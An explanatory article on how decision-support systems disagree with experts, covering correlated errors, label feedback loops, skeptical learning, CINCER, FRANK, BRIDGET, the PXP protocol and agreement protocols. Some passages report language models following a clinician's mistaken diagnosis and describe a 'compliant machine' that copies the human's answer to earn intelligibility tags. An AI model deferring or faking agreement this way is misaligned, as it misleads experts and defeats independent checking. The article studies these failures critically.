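| 0 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 18 | 9 | 1 |
| 6 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

If the doctor and the machine share no errors, they disagree whenever either is wrong, so a doctor who resolved every disagreement correctly would end up with no errors. If their errors were independent, we would expect them to share one by chance. If they share all ten, they always agree, and the machine adds only unjustified confidence. In general, if the two make a and b errors and share s of them, they disagree on a + b − 2s cases, and the s shared errors remain however well the disagreements are resolved.

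The machine is 90% accurate in every row, so builders can't tell from its accuracy alone whether its second opinion is useful. They have to compare its errors with the doctor's, case by case.

The third row is roughly what imitation produces. If six of the doctor's ten errors are habits and four are slips, a machine trained on the doctor's diagnoses will repeat the habitual errors and avoid the slips, while making some errors of its own. Its disagreements with the doctor can expose the slips. But 6 of the 92 diagnoses on which they agree are wrong, and the doctor is least likely to recheck those.

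### When accepted suggestions become labels

Independence can also decline while a system is in use. Suppose 100 patients all have colds that resemble flu. Working alone, the doctor would diagnose 60 correctly and call the other 40 flu. The machine has learned from a poor sample and outputs "flu" for all 100, so it disagrees with the doctor on 60 patients. If the doctor accepts the machine's diagnosis for 30 of those, the final diagnoses are 70 flu and 30 colds.

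If the machine now trains on these final diagnoses, 70% of the labels will agree with its mistaken rule. Only 40% of the doctor's first decisions agreed with it, so training on those might have corrected the rule. The machine's measured accuracy also rises from 40% to 70% when it is scored against the final diagnoses instead of the first decisions, although it was wrong about every patient. If the higher score persuades the doctor to defer to the machine more often, the next round of labels will be worse.

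BRIDGET is exposed to this loop because it trains on the user's final decisions. When the expert decides first, the software can store the decisions made before and after the machine's suggestion, mark the labels that changed, and leave those out of training until a test result or another expert confirms them. If the machine goes first, the expert's unaided answer is never recorded separately, so nobody can tell which labels came from the machine.

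Training only on first decisions has its own drawback, because it preserves the doctor's habits. It also may not keep the machine's influence out for long. After months of seeing the machine answer "flu" for such patients, a doctor may start to diagnose flu in them before looking at its answer.

A related loop arises when outcomes are observed for only some cases, even if no human accepts the model's advice. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a model scores each case, and the outcome becomes known only if the score passes a threshold. If a bank's model wrongly rejects a group of reliable borrowers, the bank will see no repayments from them, so retraining on the accepted customers alone will not reveal the mistake.

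### Language models that follow the expert

Experiments by Everett and colleagues and by Lopez and colleagues showed that a language model can lose its independence within a single case, without retraining, if it receives the doctor's diagnosis along with the findings.

The effect on the doctor's confidence is easy to calculate. Suppose two diagnoses are equally likely, and the doctor and the model are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, a diagnosis on which they agree is right with probability

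0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.64 / 0.68 ≈ 94%

If the model merely copies the doctor, the figure stays at 80%. The doctor sees the same message of agreement in both cases.

The software should therefore store the model's answer before giving the model the doctor's. If the model's answer changes after it receives the doctor's reasons, the software should show both versions. The revised answer may well be better, because the doctor has examined the patient, but it draws on the doctor's reasons and so does not count as an independent second opinion.

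Hiding the doctor's entry from the model may not be enough, because the case notes can also reveal a doctor's opinion. For example, a referral may mention "suspected flu" before anyone has filled in the decision field. Builders can test for this by changing only that phrase to "suspected cold" and running the case again. If the model's diagnosis changes too, they should remove the phrase from the notes before giving them to the model.

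## When should the machine question the expert's decision?

When a doctor diagnoses flu and the classifier's answer is a cold, the software can accept the doctor's diagnosis or ask the doctor to reconsider. Asking every time may seem safest, but an expert who is more accurate than the machine will be right in most of their disagreements. Suppose the doctor is right about 95% of patients and the machine about 85%, their errors are independent, and the only possible diagnoses are flu and a cold. The two disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

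- doctor right, machine wrong: 0.95 × 0.15 = 14.25% of patients
- doctor wrong, machine right: 0.05 × 0.85 = 4.25% of patients

The machine is right in about 23% of the disagreements (4.25 / 18.5). Challenging the doctor in every disagreement would expose 85% of the doctor's errors. But if the doctor gave in to 30% of the mistaken challenges, the new errors would cancel the gain, even if the doctor corrected every exposed error. The machine therefore needs to identify the disagreements in which the expert is most likely to be wrong.

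### Weighing confidence by track record

Zeni, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing Mislabeling by Human Annotators Leveraging Conflict Resolution and Prior Knowledge*, proposed skeptical learning for this purpose. Their users were students who reported on their own daily behaviour through a phone app and made many mistakes. The machine compares how far it trusts its own label with how far it trusts the user's. Mazzoni, Guidotti and Malizia (2025), in *A Frank System for Co-Evolutionary Hybrid Decision-Making*, write the comparison as a score:

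suspicion = c(m) · A(m) − c(u) · B(u)

Here m is the machine's label, u is the user's label, and c is the classifier's confidence in a label for this case. A(m) is the machine's past accuracy with label m, meaning the share of its earlier predictions of m that became the final label. B(u) is the same share for the user's earlier decisions of u. The software challenges the user when the score exceeds a threshold, which Mazzoni and colleagues set at 0.05.

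Suppose the doctor has entered flu, and the classifier gives the patient 0.70 for a cold, 0.25 for flu and 0.05 for an allergy. The machine has output "cold" 50 times before, and 40 of those became the final diagnosis, so its accuracy is 0.8. The doctor has entered "flu" 60 times and it stood 54 times, so the doctor's accuracy is 0.9. The score is

0.70 × 0.8 − 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.56 − 0.225 = 0.335

and the software asks the doctor to reconsider. If the classifier had given 0.48 for a cold and 0.46 for flu, the score would have been −0.03. The software would then have accepted the doctor's diagnosis, although its own answer would still have been a cold.

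A new machine has no track record, so its accuracy starts at 0 and the user's at 1. For the same patient, the score is 0.70 × 0 − 0.25 × 1 = −0.25. The score cannot rise above zero however confident the classifier is, so the machine does not challenge the doctor. This is useful because a classifier trained on only five patients may already report a confidence of 0.95. The machine starts to challenge the doctor only after enough of its predictions have matched the final diagnoses. If the doctor's accuracy were still 1, the machine would challenge this diagnosis once its own accuracy with colds exceeded 0.43.

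"Accuracy" is a misleading name for A and B, because both count the user's final choice as correct. A doctor who rejects every challenge keeps a perfect record and lowers the machine's. If the machine's accuracy with colds fell to 0.4 and the doctor's with flu stayed at 1, the score for this patient would be 0.03, and the machine would not challenge the doctor even if the doctor was wrong. A doctor who accepts every challenge makes the machine more likely to challenge, and the accepted suggestions enter its training data. Calculating both track records from test results, where they exist, would avoid this problem.

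### Challenging careless students

Zhang, Zeni and colleagues (2022), in *Skeptical Learning*, describe a later version with three phases. The machine first learns from every label without objecting, then starts to challenge suspicious labels, and finally asks for labels only when it is unsure, which is active learning. It challenges the user when

c(m) · A(m) > θ · B(u)

with θ set at 0.2. Unlike the score above, this test ignores how plausible the classifier finds the user's label. For the patient with 0.48 for a cold and 0.46 for flu, the left side is 0.384 and the right side is 0.18, so the machine would challenge the doctor over a near tie.

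Their software also checks whether two labels conflict. If a student answers "vehicle" and the machine's label is "bus", the software accepts the student's more general answer. In a clinic, the same rule would stop the software from disputing a diagnosis of "respiratory infection" when its own answer was "flu".

Zhang and colleagues used data from 72 students at the University of Trento, whose phones had asked them every half hour for a week where they were and what they were doing. They compared the answers about location and transport with position data. Only 21.6% of the students mislabelled fewer than 10% of their answers.

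They then replayed the data with different ways of handling disagreements and measured the results by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a classifier misses cases of a label or applies the label wrongly. Among students with more than 25% errors, skeptical learning scored 0.20 higher than never challenging anyone, and it challenged them on 23% of the cases. Among the most reliable students, it challenged 13% of the cases and gained little. Leaving every disputed case out of training gave the worst results because the classifier overused a few labels.

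These gains depend on the generous assumption that every challenged student would have replied with the true location. The researchers could not put the challenges to the students, who had answered long before.

### Why overconfident models ask too often

The early versions used random forests. Each decision tree in a forest sorts every new case into one of the groups it formed during training, even if the case resembles none of them. A forest can therefore give an almost certain prediction for a patient unlike any in its training data. Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning in the Wild with Incremental Skeptical Gaussian Processes* that an overconfident model may keep challenging the user regardless of the user's record, and may stop requesting labels for the unfamiliar cases from which it would learn most.

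They replaced the forest with Gaussian processes, which give each label a score μ for the case along with an uncertainty σ. The uncertainty is small near the training cases and grows with distance from them. When the labels differ, the machine challenges the user with probability

Φ((μ(m) − μ(u)) / σ)

where Φ converts its input into a probability using the standard bell curve. Suppose the machine's label scores 0.4 higher than the doctor's. If the patient resembles many earlier ones and σ is 0.2, the probability of a challenge is Φ(2), or 98%. If the patient is unusual and σ is 0.8, it is Φ(0.5), or 69%.

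The probability of a challenge never falls below 50%, because the machine's label is by definition the one with the highest score. This matters less in the design of Bontempelli and colleagues, where the machine requests a label mainly when it is unsure of its own and so has fewer chances to object. If the expert decided every case first, the machine would challenge at least half of all disagreements from the first day under the same rule. The rule also doesn't use the user's track record. A hospital would probably have to add a threshold or bring back the initial period without challenges.

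In tests on artificial data with six classes, a simulated user gave wrong labels 10% or 40% of the time. The forest did better than the Gaussian processes only when errors were rare and all the classes appeared early. Otherwise, depending on its settings, it requested almost every label or soon stopped requesting any. The Gaussian processes avoided both failures. The researchers also used the Trento students' location data, again with simulated replies, and allowed both versions about the same number of questions. The forest stopped improving after about 70 rounds, while the Gaussian processes improved until about round 200 and challenged the simulated user only about 15 times.

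### When the earlier label is wrong

A machine can also object to a correct decision because it learned from a wrong one. Skeptical learning checks only new labels, so any error from the initial silent phase stays in the training data. Such an error can also lead the machine to accept the same mistake later.

Teso, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations*, address this with a method called CINCER. It works as follows.

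1. The software subtracts the classifier's confidence in the user's label from its confidence in its own. According to Teso and Vergari (2022), in *Efficient and Reliable Probabilistic Interactive Learning with Structured Outputs*, this is the most common measure of suspicion.
2. If the difference is below a threshold, 0.2 in the experiments, the software accepts the label.
3. Otherwise, it looks for the earlier training case that contributes most to its suspicion, and shows it to the user next to the new one.
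4. The user can correct the new label, the earlier label or both.
5. The classifier trains again on the corrected data.

For example, suppose the doctor enters a diagnosis of flu, but the classifier predicts a cold. The software shows an earlier patient with similar findings who was diagnosed with a cold. The doctor may realize that the new patient also has a cold, or that the earlier patient had flu. Both diagnoses may also be right if the patients differ in a way the data don't record.

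In step 3, the ideal choice is the case whose removal from the training data would most increase the classifier's confidence in the doctor's label. Finding it directly would mean retraining the classifier once for every earlier case. CINCER estimates the effect instead:

conflict(k) = −gₜ · F⁻¹gₖ

Here gₜ describes how training on the new case t would shift the network's parameters, and gₖ does the same for the earlier case k. The conflict is large when the two cases pull the parameters in opposite directions. The Fisher information matrix F adjusts for the fact that a small change in one parameter can matter more than a large change in another. The full matrix is too big for most networks, so the researchers calculated it only for the last layer. They also considered only earlier cases that have the machine's label, so that the user can see why the case counts against the new decision.

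Teso and colleagues tested CINCER on standard data sets, including census records, tumour measurements and handwritten digits, after corrupting 20% of the training labels at random. CINCER found about 75% of the wrong labels, compared with about 50% for other methods, and only about 5% of its questions were about pairs whose labels were both correct. About a third of the corrections were to earlier cases. When the user stood by the new label, letting them correct the earlier case worked better than deleting it.

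This method suits randomly corrupted diagnoses, because the data will usually still contain similar patients with the right diagnosis to compare against. When a doctor habitually makes the same error, the data contain no such patients. Showing the expert the earlier case also reveals the machine's answer. In Goldberg and colleagues' dialogue, the machine withholds its answer while it asks the expert to check a finding.

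### Other grounds for an objection

A system can object to a decision without having a better prediction. The score above comes from FRANK, a system by Mazzoni and colleagues that combines the skeptical check with three others. FRANK is meant for a user who labels a series of records, such as applications for promotion.

After the user and the model have each labelled a record, FRANK first checks for an applicable rule from the user's supervisor, such as "promote anyone who has won an award". If there is one, it determines the label, and FRANK alerts the user to any conflict. Giving the supervisor this power also affects who is responsible for the decision.

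If no rule applies, FRANK searches for an earlier record that matches in every feature, except possibly a protected one such as sex. If the user rejected a woman but had earlier promoted a man with an otherwise identical record, the user must change one of the two decisions. This check needs no trained model, so it can work from the start. But it requires an exact match, which would be rare among patients described by many measurements.

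If there is no such record either, FRANK applies the skeptical check. The user may ask for an explanation and may refuse the suggestion.

At regular intervals, FRANK also compares groups. If the user has promoted 30 of 100 men and 18 of 100 women, the difference is 0.30 − 0.18 = 0.12. FRANK then shows the user some of the rejected women and promoted men, and the user can change those decisions to reduce the difference. Mazzoni and colleagues suggest switching off the two fairness checks in some settings, such as health care, because a difference in disease rates between men and women may be real.

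### Five simulated users

The researchers tested FRANK with simulated users rather than people. Each simulated user labeled 2,000 records from three data sets. The Adult task stood in for granting credit, the COMPAS task was to predict whether defendants would reoffend, and the HR task was to decide on promotions. One user, a perfect expert, always gave the recorded answer. Another was careless and gave it 75% of the time. A third answered by coin toss, and two more were simple classifiers.

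The table shows how often the final labels matched the recorded answers for users who always declined optional suggestions in the skeptical check and for users who always accepted them. "Plain" means skeptical learning without the other checks.

| Simulated user | Adult, plain | Adult, FRANK | COMPAS, plain | COMPAS, FRANK | HR, plain | HR, FRANK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect, declines | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
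| Perfect, accepts | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Careless, declines | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Careless, accepts | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

For the careless user who declines suggestions, FRANK's best result is in the HR data, where accuracy rose from 0.75 to 0.83. The skeptical check cannot have caused this rise, since the user refused all its suggestions. When the researchers switched on one check at a time, the group comparison raised accuracy to 0.85, while the supervisor's rule and the search for identical records did not raise it. The group comparison may have helped because only 8% of the employees deserved promotion according to the records. A user who errs 25% of the time would promote about 580 of 2,000 employees, 460 of them wrongly, so reversing promotions for almost any reason would correct more errors than it caused.

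The perfect expert had nothing to gain and lost accuracy every time FRANK intervened. In the Adult data, this expert's accuracy fell to 0.78 when it accepted every suggestion. The careless user who accepted everything also ended at 0.78, because the suggestions had largely replaced the user's own judgement. That is barely better than the roughly 75% accuracy of giving every applicant the same answer. In COMPAS, where the two answers are equally common, users who accepted everything did little better than random guessing.

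Some of the lost accuracy may be deliberate. The recorded answers in Adult favour men, so a check that reduces the difference between men and women has to depart from them. For the perfect expert who declined suggestions, FRANK cut that difference from 0.21 to 0.03. Mazzoni and colleagues note that accurate decisions on such biased data are not always right. In COMPAS, however, a badly chosen rule only did harm. A single supervisor's rule about prior offences lowered the perfect expert's accuracy from 1.00 to 0.65, and the researchers left it out of the main comparison.

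The researchers also tested explanations on the two users that were simple classifiers. When FRANK questioned a label, it showed the user five artificial records similar to the disputed one, each with FRANK's label. If the user agreed with more than half of these labels, it accepted FRANK's suggestion. On COMPAS, one classifier accepted 94% of the suggestions with explanations, up from 50% when it chose at random, and its accuracy fell from 0.60 to 0.53. The other accepted 74%, also up from 50%, and its accuracy fell from 0.62 to 0.59. On Adult, acceptance rose for one classifier and fell for the other, and both became slightly less accurate.

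The test measures only how often two classifiers agree about artificial records. It cannot show whether an explanation would persuade a person, though Mazzoni and colleagues take the higher acceptance as confirmation that the explanations are satisfying. The test does show that a higher acceptance rate is not evidence of better decisions.

### Real users

Bontempelli, Busso and colleagues (2025), in *Help the machine to help you*, tested skeptical learning with people who could respond to the machine. They asked students at the University of Trento to install an app that recorded data from their phones' sensors for four weeks. A separate model, built with Gaussian processes, learned to predict each student's location.

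In the first week, the app prompted the students every half hour to report their location, and the model trained on their answers; no answers were challenged. In the second and third weeks, the prompts continued, and at 7 pm each day the app also sent all of that day's challenges, in which students judged whether the model's label for a certain time was correct. In the last week, the students no longer reported their location but marked the model's wrong predictions in a daily list. Students who completed at least 75% of the questions received €30, and three of the most active won €100 each.

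Of the 77 students who installed the app, 58 sent data. On most days, they left more than half of the challenges unanswered, either because they did not respond in time or because their phones were offline. When they did answer, they confirmed the model's label 25% of the time, repeated their original label about 60% of the time and chose a third label about 15% of the time. A challenge can therefore lead someone to revise an answer even when the machine's label is wrong.

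The challenges did not improve the models, whose F1 scores were indistinguishable from those of a version without challenges. Bontempelli and colleagues attribute this to consistent answers from the students, missing sensor data and the low response rate. They add that some students may have rejected the model's labels out of frustration. The scoring also treated the students' own labels as correct, so a model that correctly placed a student at home would have lost points if the student wrongly insisted on having been at the university.

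The students rated 76% of the model's locations as correct in the last week, which suggests that the model could answer some of the half-hourly questions for them. But each student had to pick out the errors from about 30 predictions a day, and any error they didn't mark counted as a correct prediction. The students also left more than half of these daily lists unanswered.

This result suggests that the earlier simulations may overstate the benefit of challenging users. Zhang and colleagues found their largest gains when they assumed that every challenged student would reply truthfully, but most of the real challenges received no reply. The participants were few, all came from one computer science department, and faced no consequences for a wrong location. Doctors would have more reason to answer a challenge about a diagnosis, but less time to do it. Waiting until the evening reduced interruptions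 for the students, but a doctor needs the question while the patient is still there.

### When the machine takes over

BRIDGET uses skeptical learning until the user hands over command to the model. Mazzoni and colleagues modify its track records so that recent decisions count for more than old ones. Mistakes from the model's first weeks then matter less over time, and a user who has become careless soon loses the benefit of an excellent record. The printed formula needs a correction because it divides by the number of all past records instead of the number with the label in question. As printed, it would give a score of only 0.1 to a doctor who was always right about a disease that affects one patient in ten.

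The model may take the lead only if its average recent accuracy, drawn from the same track record, exceeds a threshold. Once it leads, the model calculates its belief in each label by multiplying its confidence by its recent accuracy with that label. If the belief is below a threshold β, the user decides. If it is above β, the software still asks the user for a random check with probability 1 − β.

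Because β serves both purposes, a cautious hospital that raised it from 0.8 to 0.9 would have its doctors decide more of the doubtful cases but would halve the random checks on the confident ones, from 20% to 10%. Those checks are the only way to discover confident errors, so the hospital would do better to set their frequency separately.

The user can take back command if the model has flagged cases for help too often or its recent accuracy has dropped. Either may mean that the cases have changed, such as when a new virus appears. But accuracy here means agreement with the user's final decisions, so a model that has learned a doctor's habitual mistakes will qualify to take over sooner than one that avoids them.

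## How can the expert's reasons and the machine's reasons be compared?

In skeptical learning, the machine challenges a doctor only when their diagnoses differ. If the machine also has the reasons for both diagnoses, it can compare those too, which gives four possible results instead of two. The table shows an example of each for the patient with a temperature of 100.6 °F, a strong headache, a stuffy nose and a sore throat.

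| | Same reasons | Different reasons |
|---|---|---|
| **Same decision** | Both: flu, because of the temperature and the headache | Doctor: flu, because of the temperature and the headache. Machine: flu, because the patient came to the north clinic |
| **Different decisions** | Doctor: flu, because of the temperature. Machine: a cold, because of the temperature | Doctor: flu, because of the temperature and the headache. Machine: an allergy, because of the stuffy nose |

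The doctor and the machine can give different diagnoses for the same reason. If both diagnoses are based on the patient's temperature, for example, the only disagreement is over what a reading of 100.6 °F means. If the reasons differ too, the doctor or the machine may have missed part of the case.

When an expert and a machine reach the same diagnosis for different reasons, the difference is easy to miss because nobody has cause to look further. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) discusses a system that looked for Covid-19 in X-rays and explained its answers in words. A radiologist checked 30 of its answers and judged 21 predictions correct. Of those 21, three had incorrect explanations and one had an incomplete explanation, which a check of the predictions alone would have missed.

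Different reasons can be a good sign. If the machine had based its diagnosis on a flu outbreak at the patient's school, the diagnosis would rest on two separate grounds. It would then deserve more confidence than if both the expert and the machine had relied on the patient's temperature, because one faulty thermometer could make both wrong. Software can detect that the reasons differ, but a person has to judge whether the machine's reason is good.

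### Weights side by side

The oldest method of comparison does not ask anyone for reasons. The psychologist Kenneth Hammond studied people who want the same result but disagree because they weigh the same evidence differently. *Evolution of the interpersonal conflict paradigm* traces this work to 1965, and in the 1970s the work became part of what Hammond called social judgement theory.

A researcher asks each judge to assess several dozen cases and fits a weighted sum to each judge's answers, as Lewis Goldberg did with the clinical psychologists. The judges then see their weights side by side. The invented numbers below show how this might look for a doctor and a machine that both estimate the chance of flu.

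| Finding | Doctor's weight | Machine's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 25% | 55% |
| Headache | 20% | 30% |
| Chest discomfort | 55% | 15% |

A doctor who always names the temperature first may be surprised to see how much the chest discomfort counted. The weights are calculated from the doctor's decisions, so they do not depend on the doctor knowing what influenced them. But they describe a habit over many patients and cannot explain a single diagnosis. They are also unreliable when findings such as headache and fever usually occur together, because the calculation cannot separate their effects.

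The equation that explained the psychologists' accuracy also applies to two judges. Leaving out whatever the weighted sums do not capture, the correlation between their answers is

agreement = G · R₁ · R₂

Here G measures how closely the two weighted sums agree, and R₁ and R₂ measure how consistently each judge applies their own weights. Suppose two doctors have identical weights, so that G is 1, but each has a consistency of 0.77, like the typical psychologist in Goldberg's study. Their answers would correlate at only 0.77 × 0.77, or 0.59, and they might argue as if they weighed the evidence differently.

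Berndt Brehmer reviewed the experiments in 1976 and found that people who worked through cases together moved their weights closer but applied the new weights less consistently. Much of their disagreement therefore remained, now because of this inconsistency.

Researchers use the term "cognitive feedback" for information about the weights. Adelman (1981) compared it with outcome feedback, which gives people only the right answer after each case. When people could not tell from the subject matter how to weigh the evidence, they performed better with cognitive feedback. Doctors already know a good deal about which findings matter, so they may gain less from it.

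Cognitive feedback can describe the task (how strongly each finding actually predicts flu), the weights the person gives the findings, and how well the two match. *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information* (Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues) tested which of these improves performance. *Effects of cognitive feedback components, display format, and elaboration on performance* (Balzer, Hammer and colleagues) summarizes the result as showing that the information about the task was the necessary part.

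Showing doctors their own weights may therefore achieve little by itself. The machine's column can help if the machine learned from test results, because its weights then contain information about flu. If it learned from this doctor's diagnoses, both columns describe how the doctor diagnoses.

### The PXP protocol

PXP is a protocol, a set of rules for exchanging messages, that compares decisions and reasons on a single case. It grew out of the position paper *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* (2022), in which Srinivasan, Bain and Coiera argued that people and machines both need to understand what they receive from each other. They proposed inferring understanding from what the recipient does. A doctor who refutes a machine's explanation must have understood it, and a machine that predicts better after receiving a doctor's knowledge must have been able to use it. In one of their examples,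 a machine has to predict which of two classes a point on a blank page belongs to, and can only guess. After a geographer supplies the outlines of the continents, the points in one class turn out to be port cities, and the predictions become perfect.

In the version of Baskar and colleagues, each side has five functions:

- PREDICT produces a decision on the case.
- EXPLAIN produces the reasons for it.
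- LEARN updates the side's model of the problem with what it has received.
- MATCH tests whether two decisions count as the same.
- AGREE tests whether two sets of reasons count as the same.

One side opens the session by sending its decision and reasons. The other compares them with its own and replies with its current decision and reasons and one of four tags:

- RATIFY if the decisions match and the reasons agree.
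- REVISE if only one of the two differs, and LEARN removes the difference.
- REFUTE if only one of the two differs, and LEARN does not remove the difference.
- REJECT if both differ.

AGREE is the hardest function to write. Suppose the doctor marks the temperature, the headache and the chest discomfort, and the machine marks the temperature, the headache and the sore throat. They share two of the four findings, which counts as agreement if the designer requires an overlap of 50% but not if the designer requires 60%. Baskar and colleagues expect that designers may have to train a separate model to judge whether reasons given in ordinary language agree. Most of their proofs assume that both sides apply the same standards.

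The software has to store findings separately from conclusions to detect a dispute about what a shared finding means. In one example, Baskar and colleagues treat a whole logical rule, including its conclusion, as the explanation. A rule that concludes "flu" can't be equivalent to one that concludes "cold", so different decisions would always come with different reasons, even when the findings are the same.

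A session is one-way intelligible for the doctor if the doctor sends at least one RATIFY or REVISE and no REJECT. The same rule applies to the machine, and a session that meets it for both is two-way intelligible.

A REFUTE tag alone is not enough to count an explanation as intelligible, because people may refute a mathematical proof after finding an error in it or because they cannot follow it, and the tag would be the same. This rule leaves out some explanations that the expert did understand. The radiologist's comments on the X-rays led to 17 RATIFY tags, 11 REFUTE tags and two REJECT tags. One comment pointed out that the explanation did not mention a cloudy area in the right upper lung, consistent with Covid-19. The radiologist had clearly understood that explanation, but only the 17 ratified cases count as intelligible.

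### A session about flu

Suppose the doctor opens a session about a patient from the north clinic.

1. The doctor sends "flu, because of the high temperature and the strong headache".
2. The machine has already computed "flu, because of the north clinic". The decisions match but the reasons do not. The machine trains on the doctor's reasons and now computes "flu, because of the temperature and the headache". It sends this answer with the tag REVISE.
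3. The doctor finds no remaining difference and sends RATIFY.
4. The machine ends the session.

The session is two-way intelligible because the doctor has sent a RATIFY, the machine has sent a REVISE, and neither has sent a REJECT. If training had not changed the machine's reason, the machine would have sent a REFUTE and given the clinic as its reason again. The two could then have kept refuting each other until they reached a fixed limit, which guarantees that every session ends.

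The reply in step 2 contains only the revised answer, which is another reason for the software to store the machine's original answer separately.

The two sides can agree at the end of a session and still have the wrong diagnosis. Baskar and colleagues prove that both sides will have the right decision if they fully agree and one of them has already received the answer from an infallible source, but few doctors have such a source during a consultation.

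### X-rays and drug synthesis

Mestha, Sathyanarayana and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Turn Human–LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol*, tested PXP with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one task, the model diagnosed 20 X-rays, four for each of five conditions, and explained each diagnosis in a short report. The researchers had no radiologist available, so they used a database of expert diagnoses and reports instead. Another language model judged whether two reports agreed.

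In the other task, the model proposed ways to synthesize 20 small drug molecules. A chemist among the co-authors assessed the proposals, and the researchers also ran the task with two chemists who had different levels of training. The model went first in every session, and each session was limited to ten messages.

| Sessions out of 20 | X-rays, database | Drugs, co-author | Drugs, chemist 1 | Drugs, chemist 2 |
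|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way intelligible | 19 | 18 | 19 | 17 |
| Human side sent only RATIFY or REVISE | 4 | 8 | 12 | 7 |
| Human side sent only these, with at least one REVISE | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model sent only these, with at least one REVISE | 15 | 10 | 8 | 11 |

The X-ray figures are medians of five runs. Between 85% and 95% of the sessions were two-way intelligible, but the human side never met the strictest standard, "ultra-strong" intelligibility. The computer scientist Donald Michie used "ultra-strong" in 1988 for machine-learning systems that also teach people to perform better.

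The database could not have met this standard, because its entries never change. The chemists could have, but in every session where a chemist sent only RATIFY or REVISE, the tag was always RATIFY. Some chemists may still have learned from the model, since a chemist who first refuted a proposal and later agreed with it would have failed the standard because of the earlier REFUTE.

The high two-way scores are partly due to lenient rules. Mestha and colleagues allowed REJECT only after a minimum number of messages, so early on even complete disagreement led to a REFUTE or a REVISE. They also gave the model a REVISE whenever it changed its answer, even if the new answer was no closer to the human's. The original protocol requires the two answers to end up the same for a REVISE.

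Each task also had only 20 cases, so a result of 17 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 62% to 97%. Chemist 1, who knew less chemistry than chemist 2, had more two-way intelligible sessions. Mestha and colleagues attribute this to chance differences in the model's proposals, but chemist 1 may have accepted weak proposals more readily, and 20 sessions each are too few to tell which explanation is right. Newer models may score differently.

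### When one side simply gives way

A machine that adopts whatever the doctor enters would also score well. Baskar and colleagues describe such a "compliant machine". It sends an answer, the human refutes it, the machine revises its answer to match, and the human ratifies the result. The session counts as two-way intelligible even if the machine made no use of the human's reasons.

Their proof that intelligible sessions reflect real understanding does not solve this problem, because it assumes that a revision that produces agreement also improves performance. This assumption is false whenever the doctor is wrong, and Lopez and colleagues found that language models often follow a clinician's mistaken diagnosis.

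The same problem affects the human side. When a doctor with automation bias adopts the machine's diagnosis and reasons, the doctor sends a REVISE and the session meets the ultra-strong standard. The tags are the same as for a doctor who has learned something. A hospital that tried to raise its share of such sessions could end up rewarding doctors for deferring to the machine.

In their controlled tests, Mestha and colleagues let the model revise only when doing so improved its accuracy on a separate set of cases, to guard against empty revisions. They dropped this check for the two additional chemists. They report that without it, the model's tags can indicate that the chemist's feedback was intelligible to the model even when the model's performance does not improve.

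A better test would vary the reasons and keep the disagreement fixed. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model answers a question and then receives a message that an assistant specialized in the field gives the opposite answer, with no argument for it. In a comparison condition, the model receives a neutral request to reconsider. A PXP test could include such sessions. If the model revised its diagnosis as often after "flu" alone as after "flu, because of the high temperature", its revisions would not be evidence that it had used the reason.

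PXP is at least designed to measure understanding. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 18 protocols for communication between AI agents, found that most ensure messages arrive in the right format but do little to check that both sides interpret them the same way.

### Exchanging numbers until both sides agree

In *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024), the doctor and the machine exchange numbers without giving reasons. They take turns reporting a number, such as the probability of flu, until their numbers differ by less than a chosen tolerance ε. The machine may have learned from far more patients than the doctor has seen, but the doctor can observe things that are hard to enter as data, such as how the patient reacts to touch. The doctor can adjust the number to reflect such an observation without having to describe it.

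The idea goes back to 1976, when Robert Aumann proved that two perfectly rational people who start from the same beliefs cannot disagree about a probability once their estimates are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. Collina and colleagues replace perfect rationality with a weaker condition, conversation calibration. Suppose the machine reports a 40% chance of flu and the doctor replies with 60%. The doctor meets the condition if 60% of all the patients for whom the two gave these numbers in the same round turn out to have flu. The machine has to meet the same condition when it replies to the doctor.

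Under this condition, the two sides cannot remain far apart for long.

1. For the patients in the example, the doctor's average squared error is lower than the machine's by (0.6 − 0.4)² = 0.04. In general, a reply that differs from the previous number by at least ε lowers the squared error by at least ε².
2. As long as the two sides still disagree on more than a share δ of all patients, each round therefore lowers the average error over all patients by at least ε²δ.
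3. The average error cannot start above 1 or fall below 0, so there can be at most 1/(ε²δ) such rounds.

After that many rounds, the two sides agree on all but a share δ of the patients. Their final numbers are more accurate on average than either side's first number, and the improvement grows with the number of rounds. The full theorem adds a correction for imperfect calibration, which shrinks as the number of patients grows.

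The guarantee is weak in practice. With ε and δ both at 0.1, the limit is 1,000 rounds per patient. Collina and colleagues show that the guarantee holds given a number of patients that grows with 1/(ε⁶δ³), which is a billion for the same values. These are worst-case figures, and real conversations could be much shorter, but the paper contains no experiment with doctors.

In another version, the two sides exchange only the action each rates best, such as ordering a flu test. The limit falls to about 1/(εδ) rounds, or 100, although ε now measures how much worse one action is than another. The machine must also have information on how the doctor values each possible outcome, which is a demanding requirement.

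An algorithm can make any predictive model meet the calibration condition, whatever the doctor does, but nobody can make the doctor meet it. Both sides also have to learn the true outcome after every conversation, so the method does not suit cases where the doctor's decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome. Agreement does not guarantee that the final number reflects everything the two sides know, but *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) gives conditions under which it does. It also proves that when two perfectly rational parties agree, their estimate is at least as accurate as the best weighted sum of all the features that either can see.

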